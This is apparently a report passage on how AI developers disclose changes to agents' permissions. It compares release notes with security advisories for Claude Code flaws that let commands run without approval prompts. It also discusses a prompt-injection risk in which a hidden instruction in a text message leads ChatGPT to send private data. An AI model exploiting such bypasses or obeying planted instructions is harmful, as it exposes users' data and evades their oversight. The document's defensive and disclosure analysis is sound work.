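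Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, adds that users can make an app ask each time it needs access. Apple had earlier warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access, which opens almost all of a user's files, in ways that people might not fully understand. It also warned that more autonomous agents would increase the risk.

A new indicator also appears in the menu bar when one app controls another through the override. Some testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, even for window managers and other apps they had deliberately approved. This is a reasonable complaint, because an indicator that is almost always present soon stops being informative. But if users could hide it for every app, they would also miss it when an agent began to control an app it hadn't controlled before.

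The new choices apply only to new requests, and existing permissions remain valid. Someone who gave an agent full access in the summer could install the update and see the indicator without having to reconsider that decision. Apple also lets developers of backup and assistive apps apply to keep the earlier behaviour for new installations, because those apps may not work properly with access to only a few folders.

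Apple was still revising the design in December. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) describes Private Folders, a feature that lets an app request access to specific sensitive folders without Full Disk Access.

### Whether people notice and understand requests

Research on phones gives reason to doubt that users give informed consent when they accept a permission request, though the best-known studies are now old. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean. These results concern installation screens that Android has since replaced.

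Later studies examined permission requests in context. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones, then asked them about times when apps had used protected data. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. Although they had installed the apps themselves, they did not agree with every later use of the data.

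The same research group's *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) tested a different approach with 131 people. Android normally asked the first time an app needed a permission, then applied that answer to later requests. The researchers trained a classifier to account for changed circumstances and ask again only when it was uncertain. It predicted people's decisions correctly 96.8% of the time, with about a quarter as many errors as Android's method. The phones are outdated, but the finding is directly relevant to agents, which may use one permission for many unrelated tasks.

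Research on connected accounts is closer to how people set up AI assistants today. Balash, Wu and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2022), and 52% remembered authorizing at least one outside app. In a follow-up, 214 of them checked their accounts, and 67% had at least one. The difference suggests that some people lose track of what they have authorized, but it doesn't measure forgetting exactly because the two groups were not identical.

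After examining their accounts, participants worried more about apps seeing details such as their email address than about wider access to their email, calendars or cloud storage. The researchers thought this might be because people extended their trust in Google to apps that connected to it. People could extend the same trust to an assistant with access to their mailbox, whatever its developer later allows it to do there.

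None of these studies tested notices about new permissions in AI agents. They support asking for a permission when it matters and asking again when circumstances change. They don't show how often an agent could ask before people began approving requests without reading them, as many testers did in Anthropic's coding study.

### What carries over to agents

The most useful part of these systems is the rule that a new ability stays off until someone accepts it. ChatGPT's snapshot shows that an AI product can apply this rule to outside tools, and Chrome shows that it can work on a very large scale. For agents, the person who can accept the change also needs to be notified. Otherwise, unexplained failures like the one Shay-NoodleSeed described are likely.

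Separate permission for each agent also carries over well. A user may trust one agent but not another with a folder, and Windows can enforce that distinction without information about either agent's task. Indicators are less widely useful because they can alert someone sitting at the computer, but not the owner of an agent that works overnight on the developer's servers.

Renewed consent fails when the original permission is broad. Since the strictest layer applies, an action's overall level is the highest of the separate ones:

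*r(a)* = max(*r*<sub>platform</sub>(*a*), *r*<sub>provider</sub>(*a*), *r*<sub>product</sub>(*a*))

Suppose a user has let an agent control Mail, and the email provider's scope covers both drafting and sending. The platform and provider levels for sending are already 0, so only the AI product's level of 3 prevents the agent from sending email. If the developer lowers that level to 0, the agent can send email, but neither the platform nor the provider prompts the user again because nothing has changed for them.

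Separate permissions for drafting and sending would solve this case, because the provider could keep sending at 3 until the user approved it. But users would have more decisions to make and developers would have more work, and an agent that uses dozens of apps could produce a long list of requests. A reasonable compromise would be to require fresh consent only for actions with serious effects outside the product, such as sending, paying or deleting.

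Narrower permissions still wouldn't cover every kind of change. A platform can usually tell which app is asking for a file, but not whether the user requested the task or a stranger's email started it. It also can't tell whether a person or an automated check approved the action inside the AI product. The AI company controls these trigger and approval fields and would have to disclose them itself.

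## How software security advisories work and how they compare

When a bug lets a coding agent skip an approval prompt, the developer often publishes a security advisory through a system that security staff around the world monitor. Removing the prompt on purpose also lets the agent act without asking, but that change doesn't go through the advisory system, and users may get only one line about it in a changelog.

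### From private report to public record

An advisory usually begins when a researcher privately reports a flaw to the developer, often through a service such as HackerOne, which handles reports for companies and can pay rewards. The developer confirms the problem, works out which versions have it and prepares a fix. Keeping the flaw secret at this stage gives users a chance to update before attackers learn of it.

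The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives flaws shared identifiers, such as CVE-2026-24887, so that everyone can refer to them by the same name. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the programme with funding from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and hundreds of companies and other organizations can assign the identifiers. GitHub is one of them, and it also gives each advisory in its own database a second identifier, beginning with GHSA.

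These steps can happen in a different order. Anthropic publishes a running count of flaws that Claude has found in other developers' software. It counts acknowledgements, patches and identifiers separately, because a maintainer may release a patch without replying to the report, and a flaw may have an identifier before it has a patch. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a single flaw can also have three severity ratings, from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer.

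### An approval prompt that failed

MITRE's *Claude Code has a Command Injection in find Command Bypasses User Approval* (2026) describes CVE-2026-24887, a flaw in Claude Code's approval rule that could let untrusted commands run through `find`, the file-search command, without a confirmation prompt.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.72, released on 17 December 2025. GitHub reserved the CVE identifier on 27 January 2026. GitHub's advisory appeared at 19:33 UTC on 3 February, according to OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026), a copy of the advisory in an open vulnerability database. The CVE record followed 77 minutes later, and CISA added its own assessment within another half hour.

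The record has these main fields:

- *Affected versions:* every version before 2.0.72.
- *Condition:* an attacker needed a way to get untrusted content into the material Claude was working from.
- *Type of weakness:* two entries from a standard catalogue, both for software that can run an attacker's commands or code.
- *Severity:* 7.7 out of 10, or High.
- *CISA's assessment:* no known attacks, not easy to automate, and total control of the affected software if an attack succeeded.

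GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) states that people with automatic updates already had the fix. It also reproduces Anthropic's advice that everyone else install the latest version and its thanks to a HackerOne user for reporting the vulnerability.

Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0.72 lists ten changes, including less flickering and a QR code for the mobile app, but omits the repaired prompt. Its first line announces a beta feature that lets Claude Code control the user's browser. The release therefore both narrowed and expanded what Claude Code could do. The repair later received two identifiers, a severity score and entries in several databases, all 48 days after the release, while the browser feature received one sentence on the day.

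By the test applied to other channels, the advisory explains the approval rule well, since readers can tell what should have happened before a command ran, what could happen instead and which version fixed it. It also covers the operation and part of the trigger, but not the resource, the authority used or the default. Readers would already have to know that Claude Code normally runs commands with the user's own access to the computer.

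### How a severity score is built

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. In version 4.0 an assessor answers 11 basic questions, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists with their possible answers. Five are about how an attack would work, and six are about the harm. These are GitHub's answers for the `find` flaw:

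| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity |
| Does it depend on particular conditions? | Yes |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None |
| What must the user do? | Something, but nothing knowingly unsafe |
| How much harm to the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability? | High for all three |
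| How much harm to the same three properties of other systems? | None |

The record stores the answers as well as the score, so a reader who disagrees with one of them can change it and recalculate.

NIST, the US standards agency, scored the same flaw under the older version 3.1. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24887* gives NIST's result as 8.8, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026), from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, gives the two parts of the calculation. Version 3.1 uses a formula in which each answer has a weight. High harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability has a weight of 0.56, so:

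Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

NIST's answers about the attack were network access, low complexity, a low level of prior access and no action by the user. Their weights are 0.85, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.85:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

When the harm stays within one system, the score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to the next tenth, so here 8.71 becomes 8.8.

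GitHub and NIST disagreed about whether the attacker needed prior access and whether the user had to do anything, but those disagreements don't explain the gap between 7.7 and 8.8. If NIST had reversed both answers, the weights 0.62 and 0.85 would have changed places and the score would have stayed the same. Version 4.0 has a separate question about whether the attack depends on particular conditions, and replaces the formula with a ranking. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, had experts compare their severity, and assigned scores from the resulting order.

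Both scores fall in the High band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9, and are meant as starting points. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the basic score reflects worst-case assumptions about current attacks and the organization using the software, and each organization can then adjust it. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, written for earlier versions of the system, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A severe flaw may never be attacked. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that, according to the security company VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws.

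### How a computer checks for affected software

A large organization may run thousands of programs, so it needs advisories that software can read. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) shows a simple form. It covers CVE-2026-33068, a flaw through which Claude Code could skip the question of whether the user trusts a new folder. The file names the package and gives two events: the flaw was present from the beginning, and version 2.1.53 fixed it. An installed version *v* is affected if:

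0 ≤ *v* < 2.1.53

The program compares version numbers part by part, so it correctly treats 2.1.9 as older than 2.1.53.

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard from the industry body OASIS, divides an advisory file into three sections. The first describes the document itself and includes a revision history. The second is a structured list of the vendor's products and versions. The third lists the vulnerabilities, with the status of each product and the available remedies.

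A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement records whether a particular flaw affects a particular product. The four statuses are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. A vendor that chooses "not affected" has to explain why, for example that the product contains a flawed component but never uses the part with the flaw. Vendors can publish VEX statements as CSAF files or in other formats.

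Together these let an organization automate most of the work:

1. It keeps an inventory of its software and the installed versions.
2. A program downloads new advisories from each vendor.
3. The program matches product names and versions against the inventory.
4. It removes any product that a VEX statement marks as not affected.
5. Staff receive the remaining matches, with the remedy for each.

An administrator who wants to know which employees' coding agents gained a permission last month has nothing similar and would have to read the changelog, decide which lines matter and compare the version numbers.

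### One prompt skipped by mistake, another by design

On 10 March 2026, five weeks after publishing the `find` advisory, Anthropic added six commands to the list of those Claude Code can run without asking for permission. Two of them, `fd` and `fdfind`, are names for the same program, a popular alternative to `find`.

| | Flaw involving `find` | Exemption for `fd` |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | Anthropic intended *r* = 2, but some commands ran at 0 | Anthropic lowered *r* from 2 to 0 |
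| Identifier | CVE and GHSA | None |
| Versions | All before 2.0.72 | 2.1.72 and later, inferred from the heading |
| Severity | 7.7, High | None |
| Remedy | Update | None mentioned |
| Announcement | GitHub's advisory, the CVE record and copies in other databases | The sixth of 51 changelog lines |

The flaw is more dangerous than the exemption because it could let an attacker's commands run, whereas Anthropic described the exempted commands as "common read-only operations". But an administrator can't tell from the changelog line whether every use of `fd` is exempt or only some, and has no standard place to look for the answer.

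The change that let mods call tools without raising prompts has effects closer to those of the flaw, because a mod can do much more than search for files. It would have been a strong candidate for an advisory if it had been accidental, but Anthropic intended it, so it has no identifier or score.

Deliberately expanding a tool's permissions can also make a later flaw more serious. In September 2025 Anthropic let Claude Code run `sed`, a text-editing command, without a prompt in the mode that accepts file edits automatically. GitLab has a later advisory, CVE-2026-25723, for inadequate checks on `sed` that allowed changes outside the project, and an attack required that same mode. Without the September change, Claude Code would presumably have asked the user first. The advisory describes the failed check but not the earlier decision to rely on it.

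### When a design decision becomes a flaw

The line between intended and unintended permissions isn't always clear. In August 2025 Anthropic published an advisory about its own list of commands that Claude Code could run without asking the user. The list was too broad, so an attacker could make Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's approval. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 7.1.

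Anthropic had chosen the commands on that list, and the software followed it. The mistake was in what Anthropic had considered safe, so the advisory applied to a deliberate permission that Anthropic had come to regret. Anthropic later forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update (GitLab, 2025). The March 2026 exemption for `fd` added to the same kind of list. If Anthropic found a serious problem with the exemption, it could become a vulnerability without any change to the code.

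Another advisory concerns the wording of a Claude Code warning. When a user opened a new folder, Claude Code asked whether they trusted the files in it, but didn't make clear that answering yes would let it execute those files without further confirmation. GitLab reproduces Anthropic's description of the fix, which clarified the warning without changing what the agent could do.

This is a useful precedent because Anthropic accepted that a poor explanation of a permission can itself be a security flaw. A changelog line that leaves affected people unaware of an expansion could therefore sometimes deserve an advisory. It would be unwise to depend on getting one, though, because the developer usually decides first whether something is a flaw, and a researcher who disagrees will struggle to argue that a feature is flawed when it works as documented.

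### What permission notices could borrow

Stable identifiers would be the easiest part of security advisories to copy. OpenAI published separate notes on webhook tasks for consumers and Enterprise customers, and a shared identifier would have let someone reading either note find the other. It would also give help pages, administrator notices and outside researchers a common way to refer to the change, even if the developer later renamed the feature.

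A list of affected products would also help, because a permission can change in Claude Code's terminal version before it changes in the desktop app. An advisory-style record could list each product separately, with the affected subscription plans and settings.

For installed software, automatic matching needs surprisingly little adjustment. A flaw affects versions before the fix, while an expansion applies from the version that introduced it. For the `fd` exemption, the test would be:

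*v* ≥ 2.1.72

OSV's format can already represent this change as a range with an "introduced" version and no "fixed" version. A company could then list every computer on which Claude Code no longer requires approval to use `fd`. The developer would still need to supply the old and new approval rules, because the range only shows which versions the change affects.

CVSS is much less suitable. Its six questions about harm are written for cases where an attacker has compromised something the software should protect. If a feature works as intended, the literal answer to all six is "none". In the version 3.1 formula, the impact is then 6.42 × (1 − 1³) = 0, and the overall score is also 0, which would make every expansion look harmless. An assessor could instead imagine that an attacker controlled the feature, but then almost any agent that can run commands would score High, which wouldn't help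 anyone choose between them.

The value of expanded permissions also depends on the user. Letting an agent send email unattended may be a serious problem for a law firm but the main reason a small shop bought the product. CVSS lets organizations adjust scores for their own circumstances, but it doesn't measure benefits.

A user can also resolve the flaw described in an advisory by installing the fixed version. With an intended expansion, the update itself grants the new permission. One release can contain both a fix and an expansion. Version 2.1.72 exempted `fd` and fixed a fault that let some files be written without a prompt, so someone who stayed on the old version to avoid the exemption would have kept the fault. A notice about an expansion would therefore need to name a setting that restores the old behaviour, or state that there isn't one.

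### Silent patches

Developers sometimes release a security fix without announcing it, which is called silent patching. Anthropic did this with the `find` flaw and with the skipped trust question. OSV dates the advisory about the trust question to 19 March 2026, 22 days after the release that fixed the flaw. The changelog for that release has eight lines, mostly about crashes, and none mentions the trust question.

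The table draws on five other advisories that fit the pattern: AhnLab's *Anthropics Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-21852)*, Vulners' *CVE-2026-25724* and three entries from the security search engine Shodan, *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-24053*, *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25725* and *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-39861*.

| Flaw | What could happen | Fixed in | Changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
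| CVE-2026-21852 | An access key could leak while a project loaded | 2.0.65, 11 December 2025 | No matching line |
| CVE-2026-24887 | Untrusted commands could run without a prompt | 2.0.72, 17 December 2025 | No matching line |
| CVE-2026-24053 | Files outside the working folder could change without a prompt | 2.0.74, 19 December 2025 | No matching line |
| CVE-2026-25725 | Code in the sandbox could create an unprotected settings file | 2.1.2, 9 January 2026 | No matching line |
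| CVE-2026-25724 | Claude Code could read a file despite a deny rule | 2.1.7, 14 January 2026 | No matching line |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Claude Code could skip the trust question | 2.1.53, 25 February 2026 | No matching line |
| CVE-2026-39861 | Files outside the workspace could change without a prompt | 2.1.64 | No entry for this version |

These seven are not a random sample of Claude Code's flaws, so they can't show how often Anthropic leaves a fix out. The January entries for 2.1.2, 2.1.6 and 2.1.7 do each describe a security fix, including one for a bypass that could let blocked commands run. None of these descriptions includes an identifier, so a reader can't readily tell whether there is an advisory with more detail.

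Waiting to publish makes sense because the details could help attackers while many people still have the old version. Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users were probably safe well before the advisories appeared.

The delay is harder on companies that update manually so they can test each version first. For 48 days, nothing in the changelog showed them that version 2.0.71 had a security flaw in its approval prompt. Secrecy may also protect these companies less than it seems to, because anyone can download two versions and compare them, as independent trackers already do. With a brief note that the release contained a security fix, and that details would follow, administrators would have known to update quickly, and attackers would have learned little.

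Vendors can justify withholding details of a security flaw until users have had time to install a patch. That reason doesn't apply when a developer intentionally expands an AI system's tool permissions, because there is no patch to install and early notice gives users a chance to change their settings.

### Services without a version number

Version ranges work for Claude Code because it is installed on the user's computer. ChatGPT and the Claude web app run mainly on their developers' servers. When the developer fixes a flaw there, customers have no update to install or version to check, so companies have often seen little reason to issue a CVE identifier.

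Companies differ in which cloud service flaws they disclose. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would publish CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers didn't need to act. A year later it issued CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, that could have exposed private data. Another company could fix a similar problem on its own servers without publishing anything. The number of CVE records for an AI product is therefore a poor measure of its safety, since a company that discloses more will appear to have more flaws.

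A customer may still need to know about a flaw after the repair, to check whether someone used it to read their mail. Similarly, if an assistant could send messages unattended for two weeks, the customer would want the dates to review what it sent. For hosted products, start and end dates would have to replace the version range. In a staged rollout, even these dates may differ between customers.

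### A system with too much to process

The number of reports is also straining the CVE system. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen. CVE.ICU, another tracker, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's programme had accounted for only 442 records by 9 November, about 0.5% of the total.

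NIST adds severity scores and product lists to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database, which many organizations use to decide what to fix first. NIST (2026) reported that it had processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up, and a backlog had been growing since early 2024. At the 2025 rate, NIST would get through fewer than half of the records published in 2026 by mid-November.

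On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to process every record. It now gives priority to categories such as critical software, and it moved unprocessed records from before March to a "Not Scheduled" category. Flaws that attackers are known to be using were never part of the backlog. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organization has provided one, so readers will less often have a second score like the 8.8 for the `find` flaw.

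More CVE records have not always meant more information. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented records still reached the US government's database, and one had a severity score of 10. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA set out a framework in September to improve the quality of CVE data. NIST had asked the public in August how to modernize its database. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a reply by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to the wider CVE system.

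Intended permission changes would add greatly to this load. The stack.watch tracker *Anthropic Claude Code*, which may miss some records, lists 12 vulnerabilities in Claude Code for all of 2025. One release, on 9 November 2026, had 13 visible lines that changed permissions. Developers could publish such changes in a similar format on their own sites, where administrators' software could read them without waiting for MITRE or NIST.

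## What a useful permission-change disclosure would contain

A notice about a permission change has to serve people with different needs. A user is deciding whether to keep a feature on. An administrator may need to change a setting for thousands of accounts by a deadline. An outside researcher wants to compare what agents can do across companies and over months or years. A short notice with a link to a fuller, machine-readable record could serve all three if developers filled in the same fields each time.

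### What users and administrators ask for

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They built a survey from the themes in the answers and shared it through industry contacts and social media. Eight of the 115 respondents had not noticed agents asking for permission, which left 107 for the questions about permission requests.

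Of those 107, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done (such as an audit log), 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. One interviewee asked for a permanent place to check which permissions were active.

Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A notice should therefore make clear early whether the product can now change something or only read it. Interviewees also considered whether they could reverse an action, which is a good reason to include instructions for undoing the change. The 58.9% who would never let an agent see their email or other personal information most urgently need to know whether it already can.

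A longer notice isn't necessarily better. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents sometimes skipped or read less of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make the important parts easier to find instead of just showing more.

The study is an imperfect guide to what notices should contain. Participants volunteered and described their own behaviour, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The researchers asked about permission requests and seeing what an agent does, not about announcements of new permissions. People who don't work in software may also want different things.

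One worry for administrators is whose access an agent uses. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed 10 AI governance practitioners and experts and surveyed 370 executives. A healthcare practitioner described how someone with access to patient records could create an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access, who could then get the records through the agent. Administrators would not learn about this from an assurance that existing permissions still apply, but they would if the disclosure clearly stated whose authority the agent uses.

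In the survey, 76.1% of the executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in that result. But the result is consistent with what the software practitioners wanted.

### The fields

A disclosure that met these needs would have seven parts:

| Field | What the developer records | Who depends on it most |
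|---|---|---|
| Identifier and dates | A permanent identifier, the date of the announcement, and the dates when the change starts and finishes reaching accounts | Administrators |
| Products, plans and regions | Every product, version and plan that gets the change, and where | Administrators |
| Permissions | The six permission fields, before and after | Everyone |
| Automatic changes | Which accounts change if nobody does anything | Users and administrators |
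| Tests | Tests that included the new tool and approval rule, with results | Researchers |
| Refuse, undo and audit | The setting that prevents the change, the steps that reverse it, and where to see what the agent did | Users and administrators |
| System card | The version of the card that this change updates | Researchers |

Developers should write "unchanged" or "none" where applicable instead of leaving a field blank. The identifier would identify each permission change the way a CVE number identifies a security flaw. The last field would direct researchers to a dated line in the card's log, like the one OpenAI added to the GPT-6 Astra card for dots.

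Developers can give dates even when they release a feature gradually, as OpenAI did with Wallet. In November, it announced that the feature was "rolling out gradually" to adult Pro subscribers in the United States (*Note de lansare*, 2026, the Romanian page of OpenAI's release notes). A developer may not be able to promise each customer an exact date during such a rollout, but it can publish the first and last days and show in each account's settings whether the feature has arrived. An administrator would treat the first day as the deadline.

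Another objection is that the fields for approval and tests would help attackers. An attacker can pick targets from a list of actions that run without approval, and can take "none" in the field for tests as a hint about where to look for weaknesses. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers publish a system's design, test methods and general hazards, but share attack prompts, filter thresholds and ways around safeguards only with trusted parties.

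The researchers, who work at the software company Red Hat, point out that early critics of open-source software also feared that publishing code would help attackers, but in practice it helped people find and fix flaws faster. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can usually patch a program sooner than it can make a model resistant to hidden instructions.

Still, their division works for permission changes. Users need to know that an assistant can send a message without asking, but not the exact score at which a classifier blocks one. An attacker can discover that permission by installing the product. The objection is therefore a good reason to withhold how a safeguard detects attacks, but not the permissions themselves.

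### The Apple Messages plugin

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send texts through Apple's Messages app on a Mac. OpenAI described it in about 70 words in its release notes for Enterprise and Edu customers, as the fifth of eight items under "Enterprise feature updates". There OpenAI lists the main operations, states that ChatGPT by default asks the user to approve the message and recipients, and names the control administrators can use to disable the plugin.

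The other fields can only be filled from news reports, several of which relay OpenAI's plugin guide or its answers to journalists. The most detailed are iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) and Sataua's *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026). The closest comparison for the earlier permissions is Computer Use, which lets Codex click and type in Mac apps. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes how it worked in May.

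| Field | Before, with Computer Use | After, with the Messages plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | None found | None found |
| Date | — | 20 August 2026; not stated whether everyone got it that day |
| Products and plans | Codex | ChatGPT Work and Codex in the desktop app for Apple silicon Macs; all plans |
| Regions | Not in the EEA, UK or Switzerland at launch | Not stated |
| Resource | Apps that the user allows | iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations on the Mac |
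| Operation | Click, type, use menus and the clipboard | Read, search, draft and send; not stated whether it can delete |
| Authority used | Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions | The user's Messages app; AppleScript, Accessibility and Full Disk Access permissions |
| Trigger | A Codex task | A request that calls for information from Messages; scheduled tasks not stated |
| Approval rule | User approves each new app, or chooses "Always allow" | User approves each message, or chooses "Always allow" for one conversation |
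| Default | Off until the user installs it | Off until the user installs it; administrators can disable it |
| Tests | Not stated | None named |
| Refuse and undo | Don't allow the app | Don't install it; remove conversations from the "Always allowed" list |
| Audit | Not stated | Not stated |
| System card | Not stated | None named |

OpenAI didn't list the regions where Messages is available, which matters to European companies. It could easily have done so, since in the next item it listed the EEA, Switzerland and the UK as places where another Mac feature had become available. It also gave no minimum version of the desktop app, although it had given one for other features a week earlier.

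It is hard to tell whether the plugin expanded ChatGPT's ability to send texts. A user who let Codex operate Messages on screen could presumably already have asked it to send one. OpenAI's *Computer Use* says that Codex may ask before sensitive actions, but not that it always will. For a user who had chosen "Always allow" for Messages, having to approve each text the plugin sends could even have been stricter than before. Searching years of conversations at once is a clearer expansion, since Codex would otherwise have had to scroll through them.

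The list of operations is also incomplete. Cult of Mac reported that ChatGPT can send file attachments, which OpenAI's item doesn't mention. One of OpenAI's suggested prompts, reproduced in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), is for "potential spam messages I can delete". The wording suggests that the user deletes the messages, but doesn't rule out ChatGPT doing it.

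A list of the connector's tools would help. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026), a directory page for a similar connector, lists its four tools, and none of their names suggests deletion. The page also gives the month the connector joined the directory.

The macOS permissions cover much more than the plugin uses, because Full Disk Access isn't limited to Messages. As with other broad permissions, macOS might not ask the user again if OpenAI later extended ChatGPT to another app's protected files. A disclosure should therefore state both the platform's permission and the product's.

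### What the public sources leave unsettled

Two accounts disagree about the approval rule. According to iClarified, OpenAI acknowledged that if a user gives a task "Full access" or otherwise turns off approval prompts, Messages may be unable to show the confirmation it needs before sending a text. OpenAI suggested switching to another mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* says of the same issue that tasks can disable the approval prompt, and treats this as a failure of the safeguard.

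These descriptions could mean opposite things. If the text doesn't go out without the confirmation, *r* for sending is effectively 3, but if the prompt disappears and the text goes out anyway, *r* is 0. iClarified's version is more likely to be right because it is more specific and includes the workaround. OpenAI could have settled this with one sentence in the release notes.

The missing test information matters because texts can come from strangers. The plugin lets ChatGPT read private conversations, read untrusted messages and send information out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Approving each text is a useful protection, but if a user chooses "Always allow" for a group chat, a hidden instruction in another conversation might cause ChatGPT to send private information to that group. OpenAI tested dots against malicious emails a month later, but that was a different product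 reading a different kind of message.

Readers also disagreed about where ChatGPT processes the texts. OpenAI told Sataua that the desktop app stores conversations on the user's computer by default. If the user chooses cloud storage, any texts in the conversation are stored there too, may remain until the user deletes them, and can inform ChatGPT's memories. That explanation covers storage, but a model also has to process a text before it can summarize it.

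In *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, written for other lawyers, the law firm Holland & Hart took OpenAI to mean that both processing and storage are local by default. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* states that OpenAI processes a conversation when someone uses ChatGPT. The foundation had to correct its first description of how OpenAI handles the data. The Next Web noted that OpenAI hadn't specified in the release notes which parts of a conversation leave the computer.

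Whenever a tool reads private content, the disclosure should also include where that content goes and who keeps a copy. None of the six permission fields covers this, though it may be the most important fact about the plugin for a lawyer with clients' texts on a Mac.

A notice to users also can't reach everyone the change affects. Paul Walsh, a security expert whom Sataua interviewed, compared the feature to spyware and objected that people who text a ChatGPT user will never learn that ChatGPT can read their messages. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought the comparison went too far, because the user has to grant access, but agreed that the risk was significant. People can at least learn from a public notice that the feature exists, though not which of their friends have installed it.

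### The notice

Here is how the notice could look, with an invented identifier and every gap marked:

In example 2026-08-20-A, a plugin lets ChatGPT read and send Apple Messages in Work and Codex in the Mac app (Apple silicon), on all plans. Before, you pasted texts in or let Codex operate apps on screen. Now ChatGPT can search your conversations when you ask and send messages as you. You confirm each message and its recipients unless you choose "Always allow" for a chat. The plugin is off until you install it, and workspace members can install it unless an administrator disables it under Computer Use. Data is stored on your Mac unless you save the chat to the cloud. To undo the access, you go to Settings > Computer use > Manage, then withdraw the macOS permissions. The regions covered, whether data is sent to OpenAI for processing, and whether there is an activity log are not stated. No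 tests or system card are named.

At about 130 words, this notice is less than twice as long as OpenAI's item. OpenAI knows all the missing information, so it could add it without making the notice much longer. Details about the attachments, the reach of Full Disk Access and the problem with "Full access" belong in the linked record, where an administrator or researcher would look for them.

One line rests on an inference from OpenAI's statement that administrators can disable the plugin, which implies that members can otherwise install it. It is unclear whether an administrator can block Messages while leaving the rest of Computer Use on. On 3 September OpenAI introduced rules that allow or block specific Mac apps, but didn't say whether they apply to this plugin.

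### Formats that others have proposed

Researchers and companies have already designed records that contain some of these fields. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes the one that is most precise about permissions, a file that accompanies an agent in one organization and sets out what it must and must not do. Each rule names who is acting, the action, the resource, any conditions, and whether to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. On the scale used here, allowing is 0, denying is 3 and referring is 2. Automated checks, such as a risk score, go in the conditions.

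Mavračić gives the example of a bank's payments agent. The agent may pay up to 2,000 to an existing payee if, among other conditions, the customer has passed an identity check and the risk score is below 0.70. It must refer a payment to a person if the score is 0.70 or higher, or if the payment is at least 1,000 and the payee is new. It must refuse if the customer has failed the identity check or matches a sanctions list.

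If the bank raised the limit from 2,000 to 5,000, software could compare the two versions of the card and show what had changed. Few of the release notes examined earlier would allow such a comparison. The card also has a section on who must approve changes to the rules and how to reverse them.

The example also shows why a record needs a default. A low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee is too small to require a referral, but it doesn't qualify for automatic approval either. Mavračić shows only some of the card's rules, so another may cover this case. If none does, a reader needs to know whether the agent pays or refuses.

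Policy Cards are mainly for the organization that runs the agent, its auditors and the agent itself. The bank's card includes a duty to tell customers about fees and limits, but Mavračić doesn't describe a duty to tell them when the rules change. A developer could use the format to record a permission change, but would still have to write the notice to users.

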